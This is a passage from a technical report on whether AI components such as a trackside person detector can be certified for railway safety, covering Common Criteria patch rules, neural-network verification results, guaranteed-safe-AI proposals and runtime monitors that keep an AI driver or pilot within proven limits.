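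In March, the CCUF, a forum of more than 895 Common Criteria users, complained that members also had to consult 263 pages of corrections and interpretations (CCUF, 2026). The latest corrections are mandatory, according to Common Criteria's *Publications* page. The forum asked for a revised standard as soon as possible. ISO published a new edition of the volume on assurance levels and other packages in April (ISO, 2026) and of the volume on their components in May (ISO, 2026).

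### When a certified product changes

A slow procedure is a particular problem for software that needs frequent fixes. A certificate covers one exact version, so correcting a single line of code produces a product that the laboratory has not evaluated.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, which amended the EUCC in December 2025, distinguishes minor changes to a certified product, which don't adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, from major changes, which may. The developer describes the change and its effects in an impact analysis, and the certification body decides which kind it is. After a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report and the existing certificate stays in force. After a major change, a laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes may together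 amount to a major one.

Eurosmart, the digital security industry's trade association, objected that the draft defined major changes only by their negative effects. It wanted the definition to include any significant change that affects assurance, for better or worse. The Commission kept its wording, but its examples of major changes include a repair that removes an exploitable weakness, on the grounds that bug fixes can have unpredictable effects. This is sensible, since a repair may introduce a new error, but it means that the most urgent changes are among those that need the most checking.

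The EUCC therefore lets a developer have its patching procedure certified along with the product. If a confirmed weakness has critical effects, the developer must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days but may distribute it at the same time. Customers then run the patched software before its re-evaluation is finished, which is usually safer than leaving a known weakness unpatched while they wait. A major change that repairs a less serious weakness must go through the normal review.

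The scheme also covers products that stay the same while attacks improve, like the firewall whose score fell from 14 to 4. A certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats the search for weaknesses using current attacks. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue one with a different scope. Under the rules, the laboratory that did the original evaluation also does the re-assessment. This saves work, but the evaluators are then looking for weaknesses they may have missed the first time.

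## Whether an AI component meets the conditions for certification

The metro and Common Criteria procedures use different methods and guard against different dangers, but they depend on the same six conditions. The last column of the table shows whether the camera system that has to detect a person on the track meets each condition.

| Condition | Metro software | Common Criteria product | Person detector |
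|---|---|---|---|
| A specification that decides whether a behaviour is correct | Written requirements, then an abstract B model | Claims in the Security Target | Fails |
| A chain from the specification to the running code | Refinement proofs, two translators, coded processor | Design documents, source code and tests | Holds in part |
| A bounded environment | Restricted access and platform doors | Assumptions in the Security Target | Holds in part |
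| A fixed version | A substantial modification needs new approval | The certificate covers one exact version | Holds once training has stopped |
| Faults that engineers can trace to a cause | A failed proof or test points to an error in the model, code or data | A successful attack points to a weakness in the design or code | Holds in part |
| An assessor who can repeat the checks | RATP ran its own tests and later its own proofs | The laboratory repeats the developer's tests | Holds in part |

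### Three meanings of "impossible to specify"

People who say an AI component's behaviour is impossible to specify in advance may mean different things. One difficulty is that some tasks, such as detecting a person in an image, have no precise definition. Two careful annotators can disagree about whether a shape in the fog is a person, and more computing power wouldn't help.

Other components have completely fixed behaviour, but too much of it to examine. A frozen network is a calculation that assigns one answer to each possible image. The number of different two-megapixel colour images has more than 14 million digits, so nobody can check them all. This problem can arise even when the task is perfectly clear. Suppose a network estimates a train's braking distance from its speed, its weight and the slope of the track. Physics supplies the right answer, so engineers can judge any output they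 look at, but they don't have time to look at all of them. Proof can sometimes make checking each output unnecessary, as it did for *front* and *limit*.

A language-model agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out using other software, is also open-ended. Its users choose the tasks after any certification, and each action changes what the agent reads next, so nobody can list in advance all its tasks or the right response to each. Ter Beek and colleagues don't expect language models to be used inside safety-critical railway components, because the models are not predictable enough. They would use the models to draft formal requirements, which engineers then check with conventional tools.

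The detector's task is undefined and it has too many possible inputs to examine, but it isn't open-ended, because it receives images and gives one of a few answers.

### What the detector has to get right

*Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by the French rail safety authority EPSF on how it might authorise such systems, makes the missing specification less of a problem. EPSF authorises whole vehicles or fixed installations, never a detector alone, so it asks which of the detector's mistakes matter to the train. In its example, the detector reports a human, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or no obstacle. The train makes an emergency stop for any of the first four, but for smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train.

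Mistaking a rock for a tree is harmless, but mistaking a person for smoke would send the train towards the person at full speed. The safety case needs figures only for how well the component detects obstacles and how well it tells smoke from everything else.

EPSF calls an output accurate if it arrives in time and matches what is expected, so someone must first decide which images contain an obstacle. Any two people would agree about most images, but they might disagree about one in which a signal post half hides a leg, and no document defines the right answer. A person can therefore judge most of the detector's answers one at a time, but nobody can write a statement that defines the correct answer for every image, so the detector does not meet the condition.

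### Correct code with the wrong weights

The chain from specification to code is partly intact, because the code that runs a network is ordinary software. Take a toy detector that receives the height of an object in metres and its speed in metres per second, and calculates

*score* = 0.7 × *height* + 0.4 × *speed* − 1

The detector reports a person if the score is above zero. Someone 1.7 metres tall who is standing still scores 0.19, so the detector reports them. Someone lying motionless across the rails, 0.3 metres high, scores −0.79, so it reports nothing.

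Engineers could write this formula as a B specification, refine it into code and run the code on a coded processor. Every proof would hold, and the processor would confirm that −0.79 had been calculated correctly. The error is in the numbers 0.7, 0.4 and 1, which were set in training because they gave the right answers on the examples. A reader can spot the flaw here because the formula has only three numbers and its inputs have names. A real network applies millions of these numbers, called weights, to pixels, and nobody can say what each is for.

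CENELEC, the European electrical standards committee, makes a similar division in *Railway Applications*, its April 2026 draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716. It treats building the network and the training algorithm as conventional software engineering, which has to follow the standard at the required safety integrity level. Engineers can probably develop the software for the platform that runs the trained network in the same way. But nobody breaks the system requirements down into requirements for parts of the trained network, as they would for a conventional program.

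Even the conventional parts of an AI component, such as its programming language and hardware, are not yet routine to certify. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul et al., 2024), a paper by EPSF staff, leaves open whether the programming languages used for machine learning are robust enough, and asks whether the hardware should have built-in redundancy, such as three computers of which two must agree.

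### Limits on weather, but not on what appears

Line 14 has platform doors, so its designers could exclude people on the track from the software's assumed environment. A detector is meant to detect those people, so its environment cannot exclude them. EPSF wants every application to state an operating domain, including the maximum speed, light and weather conditions, and to guarantee that nobody uses the system outside it. A speed limit is easier to enforce than a limit on fog, and EPSF asks whether the detector itself could reliably recognise when the fog is too thick.

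Such limits on how the camera sees don't restrict what can be in front of it. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) compares training images with the data that engineers enter for a conventional signalling system. The signalling data can be considered complete if they include every signal in an area, which someone can check against a list. A camera can produce endlessly many different images, so a statistical criterion about sampling replaces completeness.

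Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. They think one can get reasonably close with mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from a calibrated process. For video of open surroundings, they think this might be possible only if the operating domain is severely restricted. Engineers can detect some situations that the training images don't cover, but they can't show that they have found them all.

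### Freezing, replaying and explaining

A fixed version is the easiest condition to meet, since the developer can stop training the detector before it enters service. But its operating conditions will keep changing. EPSF mentions ageing sensors, a differently tinted windscreen in front of the camera, and new designs of the structures that carry signals, any of which could reduce the fixed network's accuracy. Common Criteria products have a similar problem when attacks improve, and EPSF asks whether certified networks would also need periodic review.

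Freezing a trained network also makes faults easier to trace. After the La Milesse incident, investigators traced the wrong speed limit to one typed number. To investigate a network, EPSF would need the version running at the time and a recording of its inputs, so it wants a robust recorder on the train, like an aircraft's black box. Investigators could then replay the event and establish whether the detector had missed the person.

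Finding the cause of an error is harder. Boucault and colleagues distinguish three sources of error that are specific to machine learning. The network's structure may be unable to represent the true boundary between the right answers, the training images may leave out some situations, or training may not have found the best available weights. EPSF itself calls these distinctions theoretical, because the true boundary is unknown. Investigators can sometimes identify a cause, as with the well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but they can't count on it. They may also have little time, because if the detector is at fault, every train with the same network has the same fault, and EPSF wants to know quickly whether to suspend them all.

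### Repeating the checks

An assessor who has the weights, the test images and the same hardware can rerun the developer's tests and should get the same results. But the rerun would repeat any mistakes in the developer's labels, so the assessor also needs separate images and labels, just as RATP's team chose its own properties and tests for line 14.

Other checks have no counterpart for a trained network. Reviewers on line 14 compared the abstract model with the written requirements, but nobody can read a list of weights and check it against requirements. CENELEC adds that it is impossible to know how much of a trained network the tests have covered. Testers of conventional code record which lines and branches they have executed. A network does much the same calculations for every image, so a single test can execute nearly all of its code and reveal very little about its behaviour on other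 images.

The assessor also has to understand the technology it assesses. EPSF said in 2023 that it had no expertise in machine learning, and presented its note as a way to start a discussion with people who had it.

### The obstacles on other lists

Researchers who started from machine learning found many of the same obstacles. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, which mainly covered robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and direct proposals for certification. None of this work produced a method for third-party certification. Researchers had mostly studied the topics separately, and on a narrow range of datasets and model types.

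Delseny and colleagues name seven main challenges. Specifiability, verifiability, explainability and data quality correspond fairly closely to conditions in the table. The other three are robustness, resilience (the ability to keep operating after an error) and probabilistic assessment. These matter more when everyone expects the component to be wrong sometimes. Robustness means, among other things, that similar inputs get similar answers. The engineers on line 14 did not need to list robustness separately, because their specification already determined which answers were acceptable for each input. Without such a specification, robustness is one of the few requirements engineers can still state exactly, and they can sometimes prove that a component meets it.

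Railway bodies have become no more confident since then. CENELEC lists four challenges for which it sees no assured solution, either in existing techniques or in those under development:

- collecting training data that are complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software
- establishing that it has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with the lack of causal reasoning

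The draft adds guidance but no new technical requirements, because CENELEC considers AI standards for safety-critical uses too immature to build on. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) calls the usual safety demonstration "difficult (impossible ?)" for machine learning, because nobody knows from the design which rules a trained network applies, so systematic errors remain possible. Henon, a director at the International Union of Railways, proposes in these slides that conventional software check the network's answers.

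Anyone who has the file for a piece of trained software can read every weight and recompute every answer, so CENELEC goes too far when it says that the structure of such software isn't visible or analysable. But they can't tell from the file whether those answers are right for the task.

### Whether a partial specification is enough

Supporters of certifying AI can point out that line 14's requirements also began as prose and drew 400 criticisms from RATP. Common Criteria claims are partial too, even at EAL7. Few certified products would qualify if certification required a complete specification.

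A requirement does not have to define a person either. European rules let applicants justify a new railway system by comparing it with a similar one already in use. According to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025), a camera system can take this simplified route if its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. A railway could then require the system to detect obstacles at least as early as drivers do. Hardly anyone had published how early drivers notice obstacles, so Tagiew and Balaji released 711 measurements from controlled experiments. They recorded drivers' reaction times and distances from the obstacle at different speeds and for obstacles of different sizes and contrasts.

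Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that B confines the informal step to one place. People translate the prose into an abstract model once, others review it, and proof covers the refinement. If a reviewer finds a mistake, engineers correct the model and use the proofs that now fail to find what else to change.

With a trained network, the informal step consists of many small decisions in the data. Annotators made thousands of such decisions about persons in the benchmark of Bätz and colleagues. Training turns these decisions into weights, possibly along with patterns that nobody intended, like the snow behind the wolves. Picard and colleagues compare the data to binary code in a conventional system, because the data determine the logic of the behaviour. On this view, the dataset an assessor inspects is closer to the program than to its specification.

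The supporters rightly point out that images are much easier to read than B, and one person could look through the benchmark's 2,500 images in a few days. But the images give the correct answer only for the cases they show, while the rule *front* ≤ *limit* covers every case, including those that none of its reviewers thought of. For inputs that fall between the training images, the network's answers come from weights that nobody has been able to review.

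The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument, because the requirement to detect obstacles "at least as early as drivers" constrains the detector only on obstacles that somebody has tried. A detector could beat the drivers in every trial and still miss a person in an unusual costume whom any driver would have seen. The problem is not that the detector's requirements are incomplete, since a partial requirement can still constrain a program in every case it mentions, as the requirements for line 14 did.

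## Proving properties of a trained network

Some properties of a trained network can be proved for inputs that nobody has tried, much as B proves *front* ≤ *limit* for all values at once. To state such a property, someone has to choose a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in that region.

Researchers have mostly studied one such property, local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input *x* if

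label(*x′*) = label(*x*) for every *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ δ for all *i*

Here *xᵢ* is one of the numbers in the input. If the input is an image, the region contains every image that differs from *x* by at most δ in each pixel value, and the network must give the same answer for all of them.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) − ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*)

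ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Let *x₁* lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x₂* between 0.1 and 0.3. The property to prove is *y* ≥ 0.1.

- *x₁* − *x₂* is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the first ReLU changes nothing.
- *x₂* − *x₁* lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so the second ReLU gives 0.
- *y* therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

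This method, interval bounds, has covered infinitely many inputs in three lines. It often gives bounds that are too wide, however. Suppose *x₂* lies between 0.3 and 0.5 instead, and the network adds the two ReLUs:

*z* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*)

Now *z* is the distance between the two inputs, which is never more than 0.3. But the first ReLU can reach 0.3 and the second 0.1, so interval bounds only show that *z* ≤ 0.4. They can't prove the true property *z* ≤ 0.35 because they don't account for the two ReLUs never being positive together.

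A complete solver deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If *x₁* ≥ *x₂*, the second ReLU is 0 and *z* is at most 0.3. Otherwise the first is 0 and *z* is at most 0.1. Given enough time, splitting always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but a network with *n* ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases.

Bound-propagation tools instead compute tighter bounds by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it and tracking how those lines depend on the inputs. Write *a* for *x₁* − *x₂*, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Then the first ReLU is at most 0.75*a* + 0.075 and the second at most −0.25*a* + 0.075. Their sum is at most 0.5*a* + 0.15, which can't exceed 0.3. This proves the property without splitting. In a deep network, though, the small gaps between the ReLUs and the lines accumulate, and the tool may return "unknown".

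Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every complete method probably takes exponentially long on some networks. The best tools now compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are inconclusive. On large networks they usually give up completeness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. Memory is also a limit, because standard tools need the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) try to get round this by spreading both over several processors, in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

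### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together fit into 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

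This network had something close to a specification because it was replacing a program. The table gave the intended advisory for a grid of situations, and the inputs were quantities an engineer could use in a requirement. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tested them with their solver, Reluplex. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved it for all 42 networks they checked.

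In one of the failures, Reluplex found a case in which a network gave an advisory that violated the property and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the requirement, as it had been with some of line 14's requirements.

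Such results could be useful to a certifier, because earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't exclude a wrong answer between the simulated points. But the proofs cover only the advisories. Whether an aircraft that follows them avoids a collision also depends on how both aircraft fly, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

Tools can now verify networks of this size quickly. In 2017, checking the first property took more than two and a half hours per network on average, and the check timed out on four of the 45 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds for each.

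### Proofs about images

VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, had eleven teams in 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on ACAS Xu and on five sets of image problems.

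| Network | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Distance, angles, speeds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | Every pixel, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Pixel values | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Pixel values | 0 | 36 | 45 |
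| Indoor object classifiers | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 100 |

VGG16 has 138 million parameters and the vision transformers fewer than 80,000, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers are hard because their attention mechanism multiplies uncertain quantities together, and straight lines bound these products loosely. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose tighter bounds for them in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

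YOLO is the most similar of these to a camera system that detects people on the track. The benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and shrinks the image to 52 × 52 pixels. A proof shows that under any permitted change to the pixels, at least one bounding box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. It doesn't show that the network classified the object correctly to begin with, so a network that misclassifies a person as a signal post can still be proved robust.

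An assessor can partly fix this with labelled images. If the network's answer on an image matches the label, a robustness proof extends that correct answer to the whole region. Researchers call the share of test images that pass both checks "certified accuracy". It tends to be low, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 scored 57% and 35%.

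Larger regions would be more useful, but they may contain images for which the answer ought to change. Suppose a person in dark clothes at dusk has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 255, against a background of 50. A region that allows each pixel to change by 5 includes a picture in which both are 45 and the person has disappeared. The detector shouldn't be required to report a person in that picture. Yet it should still report one after a snowfall or a step to one side, which changes many pixels by far more than 5. No single δ therefore separates the harmless changes from the important ones.

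The indoor benchmark starts instead from a physical change, the movement of a camera through a detailed 3D scan of a room. Limits are computed for how much each pixel can change during the movement, and the region contains every picture whose pixels stay within them. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres, which a train at 80 km/h covers in less than half a microsecond. Even the six counterexamples are hard to interpret, because the limits apply to each pixel separately and also allow pictures that no camera in the room could take.

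Another approach is to attach a second network that generates the images. In one benchmark, it generates the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the property is that the first network's estimate stays close to that distance. This property is much closer to a requirement that a railway would write. Of the 21 problems in the benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved the property in eight and found counterexamples in twelve. However, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so an assessor would have to find out which images it can't produce.

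Proof is most useful to a certifier when the inputs are measured quantities. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, with requirements such as keeping the estimate within a given range when the readings are within a given range. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. A network that estimates a train's braking distance could have similar requirements, such as that a higher speed never shortens the estimated distance.

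### Language models

Proofs about systems that process language have so far covered only small parts of a system or very small changes to its input. A VNN-COMP benchmark covers questions to medical chatbots and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The region checked is a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems, of which 662 had counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model, so nothing guarantees that a new rewording falls inside the box.

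Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a complete language model, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They vary the numbers that represent the words by a small amount, which they put at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token (a word or part of one). No other text falls within that range, so the result applies only to the model's stability around one text, not to how it handles another wording.

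Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound, but for the model as a whole, they estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is good experimental evidence, but a sampled estimate would not be a valid step in a B proof.

### Faulty verifiers and rounding

A verifier can be wrong. In the main track, the judges recorded incorrect answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN. These errors include invalid or missing counterexamples and, more seriously, false proofs, which could allow a dangerous network to pass verification. Vibecheck, which placed second, had no incorrect answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

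The judges can't always tell which tool is right, because nobody knows the true answer to most of the problems. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported them for 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. A false proof on the transformer problems would probably go unnoticed, because the benchmark's makers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. A certifier should want the same, since Matra had to prove every rule that it added to its B prover.

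A property proved for exact numbers can also fail in computer arithmetic. In the worked example, *y* ≥ 0.1 holds for exact numbers. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store 0.4 and 0.3 exactly, and subtracting the nearest numbers it can store gives about 0.099999994, so the property fails by a few billionths. Line 14's proofs avoided this by using whole numbers.

Networks make millions of such calculations, and two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Ladner and colleagues therefore check every counterexample with fixed versions of the software. They concede that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and the paper describing it acknowledged that its safeguards didn't guarantee soundness. For certification, engineers could prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding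 error, or analyse the arithmetic of the processor on the train. In either case, the proof would apply to a particular combination of network, software and hardware.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to prove what happens in the world as a result of a network's outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

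- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

They argue that tests alone can't give high confidence, because relying on them means assuming that the system will meet similar inputs in use. For a train, the specification might limit the probability of hitting a person. The world model would have to cover braking, visibility and the behaviour of people near the track. It can allow each person a set of possible movements instead of predicting one, just as the abstract operation in B allowed the train any position up to *limit*. The verifier then has to check every movement in the set.

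Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. One of their suggestions is to write the rule in logic and let a trained network decide when a concept in it applies. For a train's braking rule, a second network would then define "person", which brings back the original problem.

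They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but ε must be very small. With ten steps per second and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for one hour is only about 96.5%. To reach the weaker end of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, ε would have to be about one in 3.6 trillion.

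Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so accurate models of the world must be possible. That may hold for the powerful future systems that most concern Dalrymple and colleagues, but an error in a train's camera system can kill someone even if the system predicts nothing. Even if an accurate model exists, people may not be able to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or intelligibility.

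Their best reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The Event-B analyses of metro systems also made their assumptions explicit, but engineers could check those by measurement. Nobody has a comparable way to confirm an assumption about all the ways a person on the track might look.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand or verify the network itself. It also lets a verifier check each output before the system acts on it. This is a much smaller task when the output is a speed or a route than when it is the statement "no person ahead".

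## Keeping the AI outside the certified part

A program can check a speed or a route without any information about how an AI component chose it. The certificate can then cover the checking program but not the AI. The same division works during development, when an AI writes a program or a proof and a conventional tool accepts or rejects it.

### Accepting any result

Much of line 14's software was not safety-critical. It ran on a separate processor board, and the B models of the safety software had to allow for any result it returned.

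Suppose the other board runs train operation, the driving function, and returns a number *r* from −100 (full service braking) to 100 (full power). In the B model, the operation that fetches *r* may return any whole number in that range, so every proof has to hold for all 201 values. Assuming that train operation never requests power near the limit would make the proof easier, but the proof would then depend on unproved software.

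The proofs depend only on the range of *r*. A railway could therefore replace the driving program with a trained network, and retrain the network every month, without invalidating the proofs.

This separation also saves a lot of work. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical train protection project as having about 101,000 lines of B and another 110,000 lines of handwritten code for the parts that don't affect safety. Bonvoisin's diagram of a modern metro labels the point a train must not pass "vital" and the point where train operation aims to stop "non vital".

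*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies the same principle to machine learning. If a safety monitor is sufficiently independent of the learned component, developers can treat the component as having no safety role. The monitor then has to meet the SIL that the component would otherwise have needed. To show independence, engineers must look for failures that could spread from one to the other and for causes that could disable both. Putting the monitor on a separate board prevents the AI from overwriting the monitor's memory or taking its processor time, but both can still fail if they rely on the same faulty speed sensor.

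### An AI driver behind train protection

Suppose an AI is driving a train at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a point it must not pass. The emergency brakes slow the train by 1 m/s every second. Train protection runs once every 360 milliseconds, and its brake command takes effect one cycle later. The train needs:

- 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 m before the brakes act
- 20² / (2 × 1) = 200 m to stop

Train protection must therefore command the brakes at least 207.2 m before the limit, whatever the AI requests. For speed *v*, braking deceleration *b* and cycle time *T*, this minimum distance is *v*²/(2*b*) + *vT*.

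The program runs only once per cycle, so it has to account for where the train will be at the next check. Suppose the train is 210 m from the limit. That is more than the 207.2 m it needs to stop, but at the next check it would be 202.8 m away, and braking from there would take it 4.4 m past the limit. The program may let the AI continue only if the train is now at least 214.4 m from the limit, so that at least 207.2 m will remain at the next check.

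The AI could request full power, send a meaningless number or stop responding. None of this changes the calculation, which uses only the train's speed and its distance from the limit.

The example makes several simplifications. The table shows how far before the limit the train protection system would have to command the brakes if one of them were dropped.

| Simplification | More realistic case | Distance needed |
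|---|---|---|
| Level track | Downhill slope of 3% | 290.6 m |
| Brakes act fully after one cycle | Brakes need another second | 227.2 m |
| Constant speed until the brakes act | AI accelerates at 1 m/s² until then | 214.5 m |
| Exact position | Train is up to 5 m ahead of its calculated position | 212.2 m |

Real train protection software calculates the braking curve from the geometry of the track, including its slopes. Wet rails would add more distance.

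Only the assumption of constant speed concerns the AI. If train protection relied on it, the result would no longer hold for every request, because an AI that accelerated at the wrong moment would carry the train past the limit. Engineers therefore have to assume the greatest acceleration the motors can produce.

The certificate would cover only the limit. An AI driver could still miss a platform, stop between stations or drive so close to the braking curve that the emergency brakes keep cutting in. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that safety checks on a car alone were not enough to keep it on its mission when researchers introduced random faults into its high-level driving commands. On a metro, such failures would mainly affect punctuality, which the operator can judge in trial running.

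### Flight tests on an F-16

Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as a "white-box" monitor, whose workings engineers can inspect, supervising a "black box", which may be a trained network or a human pilot. According to the paper, this is the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, and ASTM F3269 was the first standard to make recommendations for it.

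Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why a network needs such a monitor. Aviation certifiers want evidence that software has no unintended functions, and developers normally provide it by tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Developers cannot trace any of a network's code this way, so Collins surrounded a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with monitors that can switch to a safe alternative. Collins engineer Darren Cofer reports that this kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

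The US Air Force Test Pilot School has helped to test a more demanding system in flight. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe Guardrails, a program they installed on a modified F-16 fighter. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It measures how safe the aircraft is now by the smallest margin to any limit during that manoeuvre. For a train, the backup manoeuvre would be braking, and the margin would be the distance left between the stopped train and the limit.

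As the margin shrinks, Guardrails blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. The blending factor ranges from 0, which leaves the pilot in full control, to 1, which overrides the pilot completely. An ordinary train protection system, by contrast, does nothing until it applies the emergency brakes.

In September 2024 the team completed 14 test points in five flights. They set an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the load on the pilot. The pilot deliberately tried to break these limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude range and the boundary, but the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g.

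Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a success rate of 100%. The overshoots were small, but they show that the mathematical guarantee covers the load Guardrails commands, not the load the aircraft experiences. The commanded load never exceeded 4 g, but the measured load did because the aircraft's control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. A larger margin or a better model would fix this, but engineers can only determine the necessary margin by measuring the real aircraft.

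The tests used a human pilot, although the same aircraft can fly under AI control. They are still relevant to AI control because Guardrails treats commands from either source in the same way, and a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a fairly hard test. An AI might still find combinations of commands that no pilot tried. Fourteen test points are also far too few to establish the failure rates SIL 4 requires, so certification would have to rest mainly on the proof and the model.

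Guardrails also reduced performance. It intervened well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Reducing the pilot's control further would have damped this motion.

### When the AI is the sensor

Train protection can stop a train before a limit only if it has the right limit. On line 14, the limit came from certified equipment and checked track data. On an open railway, the limit may be a person on the track, whom only the AI camera can report. If the camera misses the person, train protection will use the wrong limit, even though its braking calculation is correct.

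Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested this case in a railway simulation (*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, 2024). A trained network detected signals in images from a shunting yard, while a B model controlled the train. The researchers added a "safety shield" to the B model that used a map of the signals. The shield ignored any detected signal that wasn't on the map, and stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one.

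They also tried a separate program that checked each detection with conventional image processing and rejected any it could not confirm. They ran each combination 500 times.

| Safeguards | Distance travelled | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 units | 100% |
| Shield | 247.8 units | 82.8% |
| Checking program | 221.2 units | 63.2% |
| Both | 216.8 units | 63.0% |

Without safeguards, the network detected a stop signal that didn't exist and the train halted almost at once, which was perfectly safe but useless. With the shield, the train travelled much further, but 86 of the 500 runs ended in a dangerous situation.

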